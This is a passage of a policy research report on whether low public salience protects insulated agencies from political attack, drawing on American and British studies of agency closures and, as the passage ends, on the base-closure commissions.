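# Issue salience and the political survival of insulated agencies

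## The claim and how low visibility might protect an agency

An insulated agency is a public body whose decisions or leaders the law protects from direct control by elected politicians. Central banks are the best-known example, but nuclear safety regulators, bodies that assess new medicines and commissions that choose which military bases to close are often insulated too. Leaders may serve fixed terms that outlast an election, or have for-cause protection, which legally allows a president or minister to dismiss them only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct. Sometimes the agency's decisions take effect unless the legislature votes to stop them. Legislators create such agencies because they want specialist judgement and want decisions to last despite public opposition. It is puzzling that the protection ever holds when a decision is unpopular, since a legislature that wrote the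 agency's law can usually rewrite it.

One explanation for the survival of insulated agencies is that politicians seldom have reason to attack them. In its strongest form, the claim is that an insulated agency lasts while its decisions are technical and few people notice them, but that politicians attack it once its decisions become visible and leave someone worse off, regardless of its legal protection or the quality of its work. A technical decision here is one that depends mainly on specialist knowledge and is hard for non-specialists to judge, while a distributive decision leaves identifiable groups better or worse off. Many decisions are both. Setting the price of electricity, for example, involves engineering and accounting, and it also moves money between households and shareholders.

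If the claim is right, it is hard to insulate decisions on a subject that voters care about. Governments may soon face this problem with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). The claim in its blunt form draws on several bodies of research, most of which are not about the survival of agencies, so each step needs checking before the conclusion can be relied on.

### What salience and survival mean

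Issue salience is an issue's "importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues", in the words of the political scientist Pepper Culpepper. The review *Quiet politics* quotes this definition from his 2010 book on corporate takeovers. Because salience is relative, an issue can lose it simply because a war or a recession has become more important to voters. Salience also differs from opinion. A voter may hold a firm view on changing the clocks twice a year but never base a vote on it.

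Publicity does not necessarily mean political conflict. *Labour politics and the EU's new economic governance regime (European Unions)*, the description of a European research project, describes a common measure of politicisation that combines growing salience, polarised opinion and a growing number of participants. It also reports the objection that the news can mention the European Union without anyone contesting anything. Likewise, a central bank appears in the newspapers every month, but most of that coverage does not involve a choice between competing positions.

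Survival must be defined just as carefully, because an agency can fail in at least four ways. Suppose a legislature creates a five-member board, with fixed terms, to set electricity prices.

- Termination is the closing of the agency as an organisation, whether or not its tasks move elsewhere. The legislature repeals the board's founding law, and a ministry may go on setting prices the next morning.
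- Loss of independence is the return of the agency's decisions to political control while the agency or its tasks continue. An amendment might require a minister's signature on every price.
- Bypass is the creation of another route to the decision. The government starts a fund that refunds part of each bill, and the board carries on setting a price that few households actually pay.
- Removal of leaders leaves the organisation and its powers in place. The president dismisses three members and appoints people who will decide differently.

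An agency survives in the full sense if it avoids all four outcomes, and an attack is an attempt by politicians to bring about any of them. Some outcomes are easier to observe than others. Statutes record the dates of closures, so statistics on closures exist, but a bypass may not appear even in the agency's own records. Anyone who counts only closures will therefore list as survivors some agencies that no longer settle the matters they were set up for.

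### How inattention could protect an agency

Overruling an agency takes a politician time and uses up some goodwill, and it wins votes only if voters notice. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, argues that voters can influence governments only when governments think voters are paying attention. If so, an agency's decision can be safe from reversal when politicians think voters aren't paying attention, even if a fair number of people would dislike it once they learned of it. Research on the United States Congress starts from a similar expectation. *Who Leads?* cites work in which politicians respond more to the public on salient issues, because those issues could lose them an election.

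This mechanism has a gap because it covers only voters, and others can also reward politicians. Firms that an agency regulates follow its decisions closely even when the public does not. *Contemporary Regulatory Policy* (Eisner, Worsham and Ringquist, 2006) summarises the theory that the economist George Stigler published in 1971. In Stigler's account, voters have little reason to hold their representatives to account because the costs of regulation are spread thinly across everyone and information is scarce, while the regulated industry in effect buys political support. Low salience therefore leaves the agency facing pressure mainly from the firms that have most to gain from influencing it.

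The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways, is the standard example. As Eisner and colleagues retell the history, farmers who shipped their crops by rail at first strongly influenced the commission's rates. In the early decades of the twentieth century, farmers lost political power and railway regulation lost salience, and the commission then turned to the railways for support. An act of 1920 required it to enforce minimum rates that would keep the industry profitable, and it spent the next half-century protecting those profits. By the four-part test above, it did well for a long time. But it lost its independence from the industry, a drawback that the test does not measure and that defenders of quiet agencies ought to acknowledge.

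Lobbyists seem to plan for the public paying less attention to agency rule-writing than to legislation. In *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, Lavertu (2013) gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform that Congress passed in 2010, while anger at Wall Street was high. One financial lobbyist estimated that the act had settled no more than a quarter of the details. The Consumer Bankers Association stopped lobbying Congress well before the vote to prepare for the agencies' rule-writing, and a lobbyist for consumers worried that public outrage would no longer be there to help.

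A second mechanism works even on voters who do notice. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, argue that when politicians appoint the regulator, voters must judge regulation together with taxes, schools and crime. Regulation matters too little to most voters to decide their vote, so a governor can give the industry what it wants on electricity prices and lose very few votes. When voters elect the regulator directly, regulation is the only issue, so parties have reason to run candidates who favour consumers. Besley and Coate found support for this theory in data on American states over several years. Separate work on electricity prices in forty-nine states between 1970 and 1997 also found lower rates in states that elected their regulators.

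Besley and Coate wanted to explain why appointed regulators tend to favour industry. Such regulators may have no insulation, but the same reasoning applies to insulated agencies. An opposition candidate who promises to overturn an insulated board's rulings gains few votes, since most people will choose a candidate for other reasons. This protects the board only while few voters give the issue priority. In March 2014, 13% of British adults put Europe among their top three concerns for the next general election, according to a YouGov poll reported in *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021). Two years later the country held a referendum on leaving the European Union, which let people vote on that issue separately from all others, and it went on to dominate British politics.

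The third mechanism, deference, comes from Culpepper, whose book compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In all four countries the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, often against strong political opposition. They relied mainly on their capacity to lobby and on the readiness of legislators and reporters to defer to their expertise. Governments let small working groups that included managers draft the rules. The Dutch Peters Committee of 1997, which had a former chief executive as chair and no trade unionists as members, made forty recommendations on good corporate practice, which Dutch companies essentially ignored. Scholars of finance treat the committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper replies that it did what managers most wanted, since it left their takeover defences alone.

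Culpepper (2010) calls this quiet politics. His main finding, stated in the closing chapter of *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that business power goes down as political salience goes up. When the energy company Enron collapsed, accounting firms' conflicts of interest, previously a dull subject, drew wide attention. Legislators took up the issue, and business journalists now had a reason to learn the details. Part of what looks like deference is that hard subjects take time to learn, and reporters put in that time once there are readers for the story.

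Culpepper studied company managers, so his finding does not directly cover public agencies such as a medicines assessor or a central bank. Agency staff share the managers' advantage in knowledge but lack their other advantages, such as money for lobbying and the ability to move investment elsewhere. An insulated agency therefore probably depends more on deference than a large company does, and would have fewer other sources of influence if it lost that deference.

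Deference can also decline for reasons that have nothing to do with the agency. Culpepper's later article describes how populist parties attack expertise and elites in general, and quotes the British politician Michael Gove saying during the referendum campaign that "people in this country have had enough of experts." Morgan and Ibsen list independent central banks among the institutions under challenge. An agency that has done nothing to attract notice may therefore lose some of its protection along with other such institutions.

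### The argument from blame

An older theory implies the opposite. Some political scientists hold that legislators delegate decisions to agencies because those decisions are painful. Taking a position on a salient and divisive issue is risky, so a legislator passes a vague law and lets an official take the blame. If that were the main motive, visible and painful decisions would be quite safe inside an agency, because no politician would want them back.

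Lavertu's study is relevant here, though it measures how much authority Congress delegates, not how long agencies keep it. Lavertu examined 247 significant American laws from 1947 to 1992 and calculated the share of each law's provisions that delegate authority to the executive branch. To measure public attention to 19 policy issues, Lavertu used Gallup polls that ask people to name the most important problem facing the nation. By one measure, laws on issues that usually draw little attention contained 48% more delegating provisions than laws on issues that usually draw a lot. Public attention predicted delegation far better than measures of conflict between the parties or the branches of government. Lavertu also reports that no systematic research has found the general link between legislative conflict and broad delegation that one would expect from the theory of blame.

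Congress therefore tends to keep control over issues the public watches. This fits the claim but doesn't rule out the argument from blame. The pattern is an average over hundreds of provisions, and a legislature may still occasionally create an agency specifically to absorb public anger. Two of the boards examined later originated roughly this way.

### Salience and complexity are different things

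The claim conflates how few people notice a decision with how few could judge it. The political scientist William Gormley separated the two, arguing that regulatory politics varies with both the salience and the complexity of an issue. He named four common patterns, each with its own participants, decision criteria and typical failures. The table lists them with examples that are not Gormley's.

| | Low complexity | High complexity |
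|---|---|---|
| Low salience | Street-level politics: licensing barbers | Board room politics: awarding offshore drilling licences in an ordinary year |
| High salience | Hearing room politics: executive pay in Switzerland after the airline Swissair collapsed | Operating room politics: offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 |

Barbers' licences are easy to understand, but hardly anyone has an opinion on them. Executive pay is just as easy to judge, and it became highly contentious in Switzerland. Swissair failed in 2001, amid revelations about what the managers of failing companies earned. Campaigners launched a popular initiative against "fat-cat salaries" in 2006, and 67.9% of voters approved it in March 2013 despite opposition from business. Drilling licences appear twice because public attention to them changed while the subject remained just as complex.

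Complexity matters separately from salience because it determines who can participate usefully. In an earlier version of the scheme, Gormley (1983), in *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation*, sorted gas and electricity disputes by technical complexity and by how much consumers were in conflict with one another. He expected citizens' groups to be effective where technical complexity was low. *Salience, Complexity, and State Resistance to Federal Mandates* extends the pairing of salience and complexity beyond regulators to American states' resistance to four federal laws, including the Affordable Care Act and the No Child Left Behind Act. In its statistical results, resistance varies with the characteristics of citizens, elected officials and specialised interest groups.

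According to the strong claim, an insulated agency is safest in the board room, at the top right of the table, but it may not be able to stay there. Morgan and Ibsen conclude from case studies in several European countries that an issue's salience is not fixed, and that people create it by setting agendas from above or mobilising from below. The more technical an issue is, the less likely it is to become salient, but some technical issues still do. Morgan and Ibsen identify the usual triggers as scandals, wider crises, and people who lost out under a quiet arrangement and seek allies. In Denmark, union members rejected several deals that union leaders and employers had reached in private, after the media and opponents inside the unions had shown which groups would lose. The leading union figures concluded that they had to consider possible losers beforehand.

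Some issues carry more of this latent noise than others. Morgan and Ibsen contrast technical standards, which rarely stir anyone, with finance, which was quiet until 2008 but always had the potential to be loud because it affected so many people. In this report's terms, a technical decision that is also distributive affects people who could be made to care about it. An issue's complexity can also change. Cizmar argues in *“Easy Issues” in American Politics* that issues become easy through political discourse rather than by nature, though only within limits. A campaigner who cannot teach voters how a drug trial works can still show them a patient on camera.

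### Reputation as a rival explanation

When voters care about an agency's subject but cannot judge it for themselves, they have to trust somebody. The main rival to the claim centers on whom they trust. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, has argued in works such as *State Building through Reputation Building* that agencies gain room to act by earning a reputation for competence among the groups they deal with. A politician who overrules a respected agency also has to confront its admirers and explain why the experts were wrong. On this view, an agency wants its good work to be seen, because obscurity leaves it without defenders.

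The two accounts agree about low-profile agencies whose decisions nobody contests, but they differ about a visible agency that is making somebody worse off. The strong claim predicts an attack on such an agency, while Carpenter's account predicts that politicians will first consider who would defend it.

Culpepper's critics have found something similar in business politics. Morgan and Ibsen cite work on German banks that wanted looser European capital requirements (the rules on how much of its own money a bank must hold against losses) and deliberately drew public attention to this technical matter. The banks persuaded other firms and trade unions that the rules would choke off credit to small and medium-sized companies. The support of these allies made looser rules attractive to politicians who were thinking about votes, and the banks got their way. The same tactic failed in Britain in 2016,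 where supporters of leaving the European Union dismissed business warnings as "Project Fear". Publicity helped the side that could win over sympathetic allies, and technical knowledge alone was not enough to do so in either country.

### A small model

A single inequality can hold both accounts. It is an illustration only, and none of the authors above proposed it. Let *s* be the salience of the agency's decisions, from 0 (no voter gives them any weight) to 1 (every voter does). Let *v* be the net votes a politician would gain by overriding the agency if every voter gave the matter weight, in percentage points. It is negative if the agency is popular. Let *c* be what the attack costs the politician, in the same unit: the time, the lost allies, the court cases. An attack pays when

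*s* × *v* > *c*.

If *c* = 2 and an agency's decisions annoy people enough that *v* = 10, then at a salience of 0.1 the politician would gain 1 point by attacking. This is less than *c*, so the politician leaves the agency alone. At a salience of 0.5 the gain is 5 points, which is more than *c*, so the politician attacks. The threshold between the two outcomes is *s* = *c*/*v* = 0.2. The agency's conduct is the same in both cases and the difference in salience leads to the attack, as supporters of the strong claim describe.

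If the agency is popular, with *v* = −10, an attacker would lose 1 point at a salience of 0.1 and 5 points at 0.5, before subtracting *c*. Added salience therefore makes this agency safer. Carpenter's account fits this case, and it also involves *c*, because loyal allies make an agency harder to attack at any level of salience.

The disagreement is therefore about *v*. The strong claim assumes that once a decision leaves somebody worse off, *v* is positive and large compared with *c*. That may often be true, but it is less obvious than it sounds and has to be shown case by case. The people who lose from a decision may be far outnumbered by those who gain. Also, *v* measures the votes a politician could win by overriding the agency, not how angry voters are about its decision. A minister who takes back the power to set electricity prices will be responsible for the next increase. If voters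 would then blame the minister, *v* can be near zero even when they thoroughly dislike the board, which is the argument from blame in another form.

Legal protection raises *c*. If for-cause protection and fixed terms take it from 2 to 6, the annoying agency with *v* = 10 is safe up to a salience of 0.6 instead of 0.2. *c* also depends on the kind of attack, since closing an agency usually takes a new law, while dismissing its chair may take one letter, if the courts allow it. If the gain from an attack is 5 points, a dismissal with *c* = 2 is worth it and a closure with *c* = 8 is not. A rise in salience should therefore often lead first to a removal or a bypass, with termination later or never.

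The inequality leaves out the organised interests from Stigler's theory. They could be included as an extra reward, *g*, which a politician gets however few voters are watching, so that an attack is worthwhile when *s* × *v* + *g* > *c*. With *g* = 3 and the other numbers as in the first example, a politician would attack the annoying agency even at a salience of 0.1, so low salience does not protect an agency when organised interests offer a large enough reward.

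### What would count against the claim

The clearest evidence against the claim would be a long-lived agency that makes visible decisions, imposes real losses on identifiable people, and keeps its powers and leaders. One such case would weaken the strong form of the claim. Many cases, especially where legal protection was weak, would suggest that reputation is the main thing protecting agencies. Attacks on agencies that hardly any voter had heard of would also count against the claim, because they would point to organised interests or to a new government removing its predecessor's appointees. Checking for such attacks requires studying obscure agencies too, since a collection of famous fights includes only agencies that became visible and cannot show how often obscure ones lose their powers or leaders.

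Timing is a harder problem because attacks themselves make news. When a president denounces an agency's chair, coverage jumps, so a researcher who compares attacks with newspaper mentions in the same year will find a strong relation even if salience caused none of the attacks. Opponents also create attention on purpose. *Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking* describes how organised pressure campaigns occasionally turn agency rules into some of the most hotly contested policies of the day. In such cases, somebody decided to fight before the issue became salient. To support the claim, salience has to rise before the first serious move against the agency, preferably for an outside reason such as an accident or a jump in prices. Polls are a better guide here than press cuttings because they measure directly what matters to voters. But when voters are asked about the nation's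 most important problem, they name "the economy" or "health", and almost never a particular board.

Selection also complicates the comparison. The conference abstract of *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* links the issues that the public is most likely to rank first to less delegated discretion and more insulated agencies. Lavertu's explanation, which he takes from the political scientist Terry Moe, is that interest groups press for tight laws and well-protected agencies where they expect the public to weigh in one day. Agencies in salient fields would then start with a higher *c* and with less power that anyone would want to take. If they lasted as long as agencies in less salient fields, salience could still be harmful, because their stronger protection might be offsetting the harm. The same study found that an issue's long-run salience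 predicts delegation, while attention at the time of enactment adds little. A test should therefore measure whether an agency's subject became more salient than it was when the legislature designed the agency.

Agencies also tend to become more visible at the same time as their decisions do more harm to some group, which makes it difficult to tell whether the visibility or the harm provoked an attack. The informative cases are those in which only one of the two changed, such as an agency that became famous without hurting anybody, or one whose decisions did steadily more harm to some group while the public paid little attention.

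## Which agencies have been closed: the American and British records

Lists of closures are a good place to start testing the claim because they include obscure agencies as well as famous ones. Political scientists have studied two large sets of cases, one covering half a century of separate American decisions and the other a single British government's review of about 400 bodies.

### How often American agencies close

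Scholars long assumed that government agencies almost never close. The best evidence came from Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, which looked at American agencies in 1923 and in 1973. Of the 421 agencies he examined, only 27 had closed. About 85% of those that existed in 1923 were still there fifty years later.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, argues that Kaufman's sample favoured durable agencies. Kaufman compared snapshots from 1923 and 1973, which miss any agency created and closed between them. The agencies in the 1923 snapshot had already outlived others of their generation, and those that first appeared in 1973 could not be counted as closed. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which leaves out the independent commissions that matter most for a study of insulation. Earlier research suggested that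 regulators inside departments fare better than these commissions.

Lewis instead followed agencies from their creation. He used the federal government's official directory to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory commissions, bodies shared with other countries, and educational and research institutions. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (about 60%) had closed.

The two results differ partly because Kaufman and Lewis defined closure differently. Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, in *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, suspect that Kaufman's selection was somewhat conservative and that Lewis's criteria overstate mortality. Kaufman counted an agency as closed only when the boundary around a group of staff disappeared. Lewis also counted agencies that changed their name, location and functions together, even if many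 of the staff continued their work elsewhere. When Congress closed the National Biological Service in 1995, for example, most of its people and work moved to the Geological Survey.

This matches the definition of termination used here, but it means that a closure need not be a defeat. When the federal government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it closed four older narcotics agencies. Each counts as a termination, although supporters of tougher drug enforcement gained from the change. Other agencies, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation, had a temporary job and closed when it was done. Lewis's 60% is therefore a fair estimate of how often organisations disappear, but it overestimates how often politicians attack an agency and win.

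### Changes of government

Lewis then estimated how different conditions alter an agency's hazard rate, which is the chance that it closes in a given year if it has survived until then. With 251 closures in 6,550 agency-years, the average was just under 4% a year. If the president belongs to a different party from the president in office when the agency began, the hazard is about 67% higher, so a 3% annual risk would become 5%. The hazard is about twice as high when one party holds both the White House and Congress as when the parties share control. It is highest when one party created the agency while controlling both branches and the other party now controls both, a change that Lewis estimates more than triples the hazard.

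His explanation is that opponents who failed to prevent an agency's creation try to close it once they have the votes. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics had annoyed members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices. The Farm Bureau Federation, a conservative farmers' organisation, had consistently opposed it, and a community survey in Mississippi had angered Southern conservatives by touching on race. When Dwight Eisenhower became president, his agriculture secretary closed the bureau and gave its functions to two other agencies. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, closed in 1995. Republicans had resented its expansion into subjects such as health care, but could not act until they won control of Congress.

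Both agencies did technical work, and probably few Americans voted with either in mind. They count against the strong form of the claim, because low salience did not protect them once an organised opponent gained power. Two cases alone are weak evidence, but the effect of party turnover holds across hundreds of agencies, most of them obscure. However, Lewis did not measure salience, so his results do not show whether the same change of government would have harmed well-known agencies more than obscure ones, or less.

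A public scandal may determine when politicians attack an agency, while party loyalties affect whether they try to reform or abolish it. In 1950 and 1951, congressional investigators examined loans by the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. Both parties criticised the outside influence on its lending. Democrats mainly wanted to reorganise the corporation under a single administrator, whereas Republicans called it part of an "influence racket" and wanted to abolish it.

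Some closures have little to do with hostility. The hazard of closure was more than twice as high in wartime, which Lewis attributes to presidents reorganising agencies to mobilise.

### Bad news and the five-year peak

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, give bad publicity a larger role. They observe that agencies seldom make the news, and that the news is usually bad when they do. A politician who creates an agency does not know whether it will be competent or loyal, and learns mainly from occasional failures. Closing it is expensive and practically irreversible, so the politician has reason to wait for more evidence. Few agencies should therefore be closed in their first years. The risk should then rise as failures accumulate at the worst agencies, and fall as the others build a clean record.

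Carpenter and Lewis found that, among agencies created since 1946, the risk of closure rose at first, peaked about five years after an agency began, and then declined. This contradicts the economist Anthony Downs's older view that an agency is in most danger just after its creation and grows steadily safer. Kuipers and colleagues, who studied 142 independent federal agencies, also found that external pressures matter most in an organisation's adolescence.

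Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to close when deficits were high. Their model predicts this because closing an agency is expensive. Politicians usually justify closures as savings, but a government has to pay departing staff and placate the agency's clients, and it often has to fund the same work somewhere else. In 1996, when Republicans wanted to abolish the Department of Energy, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, cited an official study of similar proposals from the Reagan years. The study had put the savings at only $3.5 million, from eliminating the secretary's own office and staff.

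Their clearest example of a failure that led to a closure is the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised savings and loan associations, the lenders that specialised in mortgages. After the highly publicised collapse of many of these lenders, Congress abolished the board in 1989 and divided its duties among three other bodies. The case fits the claim in one respect, since a technical regulator was abolished once its work became visible and costly. But the board's work became visible because of a failure, so the case is weak evidence about a regulator that becomes just as visible while doing its job well. In the learning model, a long record without failures makes an agency safer.

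The statistical evidence for the model is also indirect, because it rests on when agencies closed, and other causes could produce the same peak. Carpenter and Lewis themselves mention one that need not involve publicity. The coalition that created an agency may protect it at first and then dissolve, leaving the agency exposed until it finds new supporters.

### Whether insulation lengthens an agency's life

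If politicians close so many agencies, insulating one may seem pointless. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), Lewis tested whether insulated agencies nevertheless live longer. By insulation he meant protection from the president specifically, and he recorded five forms of it:

- creation by statute, where the alternative is an order from the president or a department head;
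- exemption from the power that presidents had until the 1980s to reorganise agencies unless Congress objected;
- exemption from the normal review of budget requests by the president's Office of Management and Budget;
- fixed terms for leaders;
- party-balancing rules, which limit how many members of a board may come from one party.

Lewis used a survival-time model, which has the form

ln *T* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *u*.

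Here *T* is the number of years from an agency's creation to its closure. Each *x* is 1 if the agency has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each *b* is the coefficient for that feature. The constant *a* is the baseline for an agency with none of these features, and *u* stands for everything else that affects how long an agency lasts. Around 40% of the agencies were still open when the records ended in 1997. For these, the model uses only the fact that they had lasted until then.

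The left side is a logarithm, so adding *b* to it multiplies the expected life by e to the power *b*. The coefficient for party-balancing rules is 1.16, and e to the power 1.16 is about 3.2. If an agency without such a rule had an expected life of 10 years, an otherwise identical agency with one would have an expected life of about 32 years. The table converts the main coefficients in the same way.

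| Feature | Coefficient | Standard error | Expected life multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 0.49 | 0.18 | 1.6 |
| Exempt from presidential reorganisation | 2.45 | 0.77 | 11.6 |
| Exempt from normal budget review | 1.41 | 0.52 | 4.1 |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 0.43 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Party-balancing rules | 1.16 | 0.55 | 3.2 |
| Run by a board or commission | −0.69 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
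| Regulates | 0.94 | 0.31 | 2.6 |

The largest estimate, for agencies exempt from reorganisation, is the least reliable. Only one of these agencies closed, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, and Lewis warns that so few closures could inflate the estimate. The party-balancing result comes from only 23 agencies. Its standard error implies a 95% range from barely above 1 to more than 9, so the rule probably helps agencies survive, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

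Fixed terms are the closest thing in these data to for-cause protection, and their effect is weak. The 95% range runs from about 0.8 to 2.9, which includes no effect. Research by Cree Jones, Tyler Lindley and Thomas Smith, summarised in ProMarket's *Agency Independence*, similarly suggests that limits on dismissal had surprisingly little influence on how agencies behaved until political polarisation grew. The Supreme Court has since removed such limits for independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

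An agency under a board or commission can expect to last about half as long as an otherwise similar agency with a single head. Lewis suggests that commissions are easier targets because official reports have so often criticised them as slow and inefficient. Fixed terms are associated with a life about 1.5 times as long. These ratios multiply, so a commission with fixed terms but no party-balancing rule can expect about three-quarters (0.5 × 1.5) of the life of a single-headed agency with neither feature. With a party-balancing rule as well, its expected life is nearly two and a half times that of the same single-headed agency. A board with fixed terms may therefore not be enough to make an agency last.

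Congress could repeal the protections that insulate agencies, but in Lewis's view it mostly doesn't want to. Presidents differ sharply from one another, while the middle of Congress shifts slowly. An agency that presidents cannot easily steer stays close to what the middle of Congress prefers, so Congress has less reason to close it. Party-balancing rules are useful evidence because they hardly make an agency harder to close. If they still lengthen its life, that may be because they keep its decisions acceptable. But Lewis could not measure those decisions, so he had to assume that insulated agencies stay close to what Congress prefers. Agencies with party-balancing rules may instead last longer because a board with members from both parties has friends in power after every election.

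As a senator in the 1930s, Harry Truman wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the waterways because "Transportation should be no political football." But as president, he complained that transport policy had become fragmented and supported a single department that he could direct.

Protection from the president does not help much against Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment was exempt from normal budget review because it belonged to the legislative branch, but Congress itself closed it. An agency can also survive without staying independent. Members of the National Labor Relations Board serve fixed terms, but research cited by Lewis found that presidents gained control of the board through appointments in about two years on average. The board has never closed, so a list of terminations would not show this loss of independence.

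### Britain's mass reorganisation

The British record includes bodies that lost their independence while their work continued, as well as bodies that closed. In 2011 the coalition government of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats proposed reforms to about 400 public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers. The press called the reforms the "bonfire of the quangos", after the British nickname for such bodies. Anthony Bertelli and Andrew Sinclair, who studied the reforms, wrote in a post for the Midwest Political Science Association (MPSA) that the government ended the independence of 32% of the bodies. It absorbed some into departments and abolished the functions of others. American agencies, by comparison, closed at an average rate of just under 4% a year. A British government with a majority in Parliament can usually change an agency's status without bargaining with a separately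 elected president or legislature, so agencies are easier to attack there.

Bertelli and Sinclair (2015), in *Mass Administrative Reorganization, Media Attention, and the Paradox of Information*, asked whether newspaper coverage affected an agency's chances of survival. They measured an agency's salience by its overall coverage and by its coverage in two groups of newspapers, those popular with the government's core supporters and those read by supporters of its junior partner. Separating the newspapers is useful because politicians have more reason to worry about some readers than others. Coverage is only a loose measure of issue salience, however, since readers may not care about an agency in the news.

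Agencies that were prominent in newspapers read by the government's core supporters, mainly Conservatives, were less likely to lose their independence. Prominence in newspapers read by the junior partner's supporters had no such effect. This goes against the strong claim, because agencies were safer when they had the attention of the voters the main governing party most needed to keep.

The post for MPSA gives a possible reason. A government that ends an agency's independence becomes more closely identified with results in that area, and it remains responsible even if it abolishes the function. A well-known agency is therefore risky to take over, much as the argument from blame would predict. Carpenter's reputation theory could also explain the result if these newspapers mainly covered agencies that their readers valued. The amount of coverage alone does not show which explanation is right,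 since a newspaper may also cover an agency often because it wants the agency closed.

Overall coverage instead made the government's decisions harder to predict, as did an agency's youth. Bertelli and Sinclair call the effect of coverage a paradox, because more information should make decisions more orderly. They suggest that heavy coverage disrupts how a government normally learns about its agencies. For example, a minister who would otherwise have relied on a civil servant's briefing may already have read about the agency in the newspaper.

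To detect whether coverage made agencies' fates less predictable, the study used a version of a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes that lets the size of unmeasured influences differ between agencies. The ordinary version calculates a score from an agency's known features and turns it into a probability. The extended version first divides the score by a number that grows with coverage, which pulls the probability towards one half. As an illustration, if heavy coverage doubled the spread of the unmeasured influences, a 32% chance of losing independence would rise to about 41%, and a 70% chance would fall to about 60%. Most British bodies kept their independence, so for a typical one, more uncertainty means more risk. This gives the claim some support, but it falls well short of showing that visible agencies regularly come under attack.

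Bertelli and Sinclair (2018), in *Democratic accountability and the politics of mass administrative reorganization*, divided the British decisions into separate choices about an agency's independence, organisation and function. They argue that each choice has different political drawbacks, depending on how far it makes ministers answerable for the results. The policy positions of the parties and agencies mattered when the choices were analysed separately, but an analysis of survival alone did not detect any of this influence.

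The government also faced little continued media attention over the agencies it ended. In *Media attention and the demise of agency independence*, Bertelli, Sinclair and Lee (2015) considered that coverage of an agency might rise after its termination if strong allies protested, or might fall if its allies were weak. To separate the effect of the decision from general changes in the news, they compared the change in coverage for terminated agencies with the change for the others. They found that coverage of the terminated agencies fell after the decision.

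This may reassure politicians who expect an outcry. But some decline is almost automatic, because a closed agency no longer issues reports or press releases. Ministers may also have chosen agencies they expected nobody to defend. The finding shows that the agencies this government chose closed with little outcry, but closing one with powerful supporters might have caused more.

### Salient agencies start out different

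*Issue-Specific Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation in US Federal Agencies* (Lavertu, 2013) found that insulated designs are more common on issues that the public tends to rank as most important, so well-known agencies tend to start with more protection than obscure ones. Lavertu measured how volatile and contested policy had been in each issue area. These measures explained insulation about as well as the usual measures of conflict between the president and Congress.

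Suppose high salience halves an agency's expected life, but Congress gives a party-balancing rule to every agency in a salient field and to no others. On Lewis's estimate, the rule multiplies expected life by 3.2, so the salient agencies would last 1.6 times as long as the rest. A researcher who compared only lifetimes would conclude that salience protects agencies.

Lewis's own estimates, conversely, account for what an agency did and whether government was divided at its creation, but not for how salient its subject was. If insulated agencies tend to work in salient fields and salience makes agencies less likely to survive, his estimates understate how well insulation protects them. If salience instead helps agencies survive, as it seems to have done for some British bodies, his estimates overstate that protection.

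Politicians also attach more conditions to agencies in salient fields. *Explaining the Accountability of Independent Agencies* (Koop 2011) examined the statutes of 103 independent agencies in the Netherlands and found that agencies dealing with more salient issues had more duties to report and provide information. So did agencies whose statutes dated from times when accountability was a prominent issue. An agency with these duties can remain insulated, because a duty to report does not give a minister the final decision. But the duties give politicians a milder option than closure when voters complain, and a record of closures does not capture that pressure.

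Neither the American nor the British records allow the full test described earlier. Lewis had data on legal protections and closures, but not on salience. Bertelli and Sinclair had data on newspaper coverage and losses of independence, but only from one government's review, so they could not track how an agency fares as its subject becomes more salient over the years. The closure statistics show that obscurity alone doesn't keep an agency safe, but not whether greater visibility would have made the same agencies less safe.

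Lavertu's later work also supports the argument from blame more than his earlier figures did. His main finding is unchanged in *For fear of popular politics?* (2015), but some of the results suggest that when conflict among legislators is severe enough, the fear of future attention leads them to delegate more. Conflict is usually less severe than that, but when it is severe enough, legislators may delegate a decision to an agency because the decision is visible and painful.

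## Base closures and Medicare costs: two boards built for painful decisions

The United States Congress has twice set up a body to make cuts that many members of Congress wanted but few would vote for. The Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) commissions chose military bases for closure in five rounds between 1988 and 2005. The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB), which Congress created in 2010, was meant to hold down spending on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. American Medical News (2012) reported that IPAB's designers modelled it on the BRAC commissions.

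All five lists of base closures took effect, although they eliminated tens of thousands of local jobs and dealt with national defence. The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB) never had a member or made a decision, and Congress repealed it in 2018. If visible losses provoke politicians, we would expect Congress to have abolished the base closure commissions instead.

### Why Congress gave up choosing bases

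Closing a military base saves every taxpayer a little but costs one district a lot, so members of Congress with bases to protect had good reason to protect one another's. A 1977 law made this easier by requiring the Pentagon to send Congress studies of the budgetary, economic, environmental and military effects of any major closure, which opponents could challenge in court. No major base closed between 1977 and 1991, according to *Military Base Closures*, a history of the first four closure rounds by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service.

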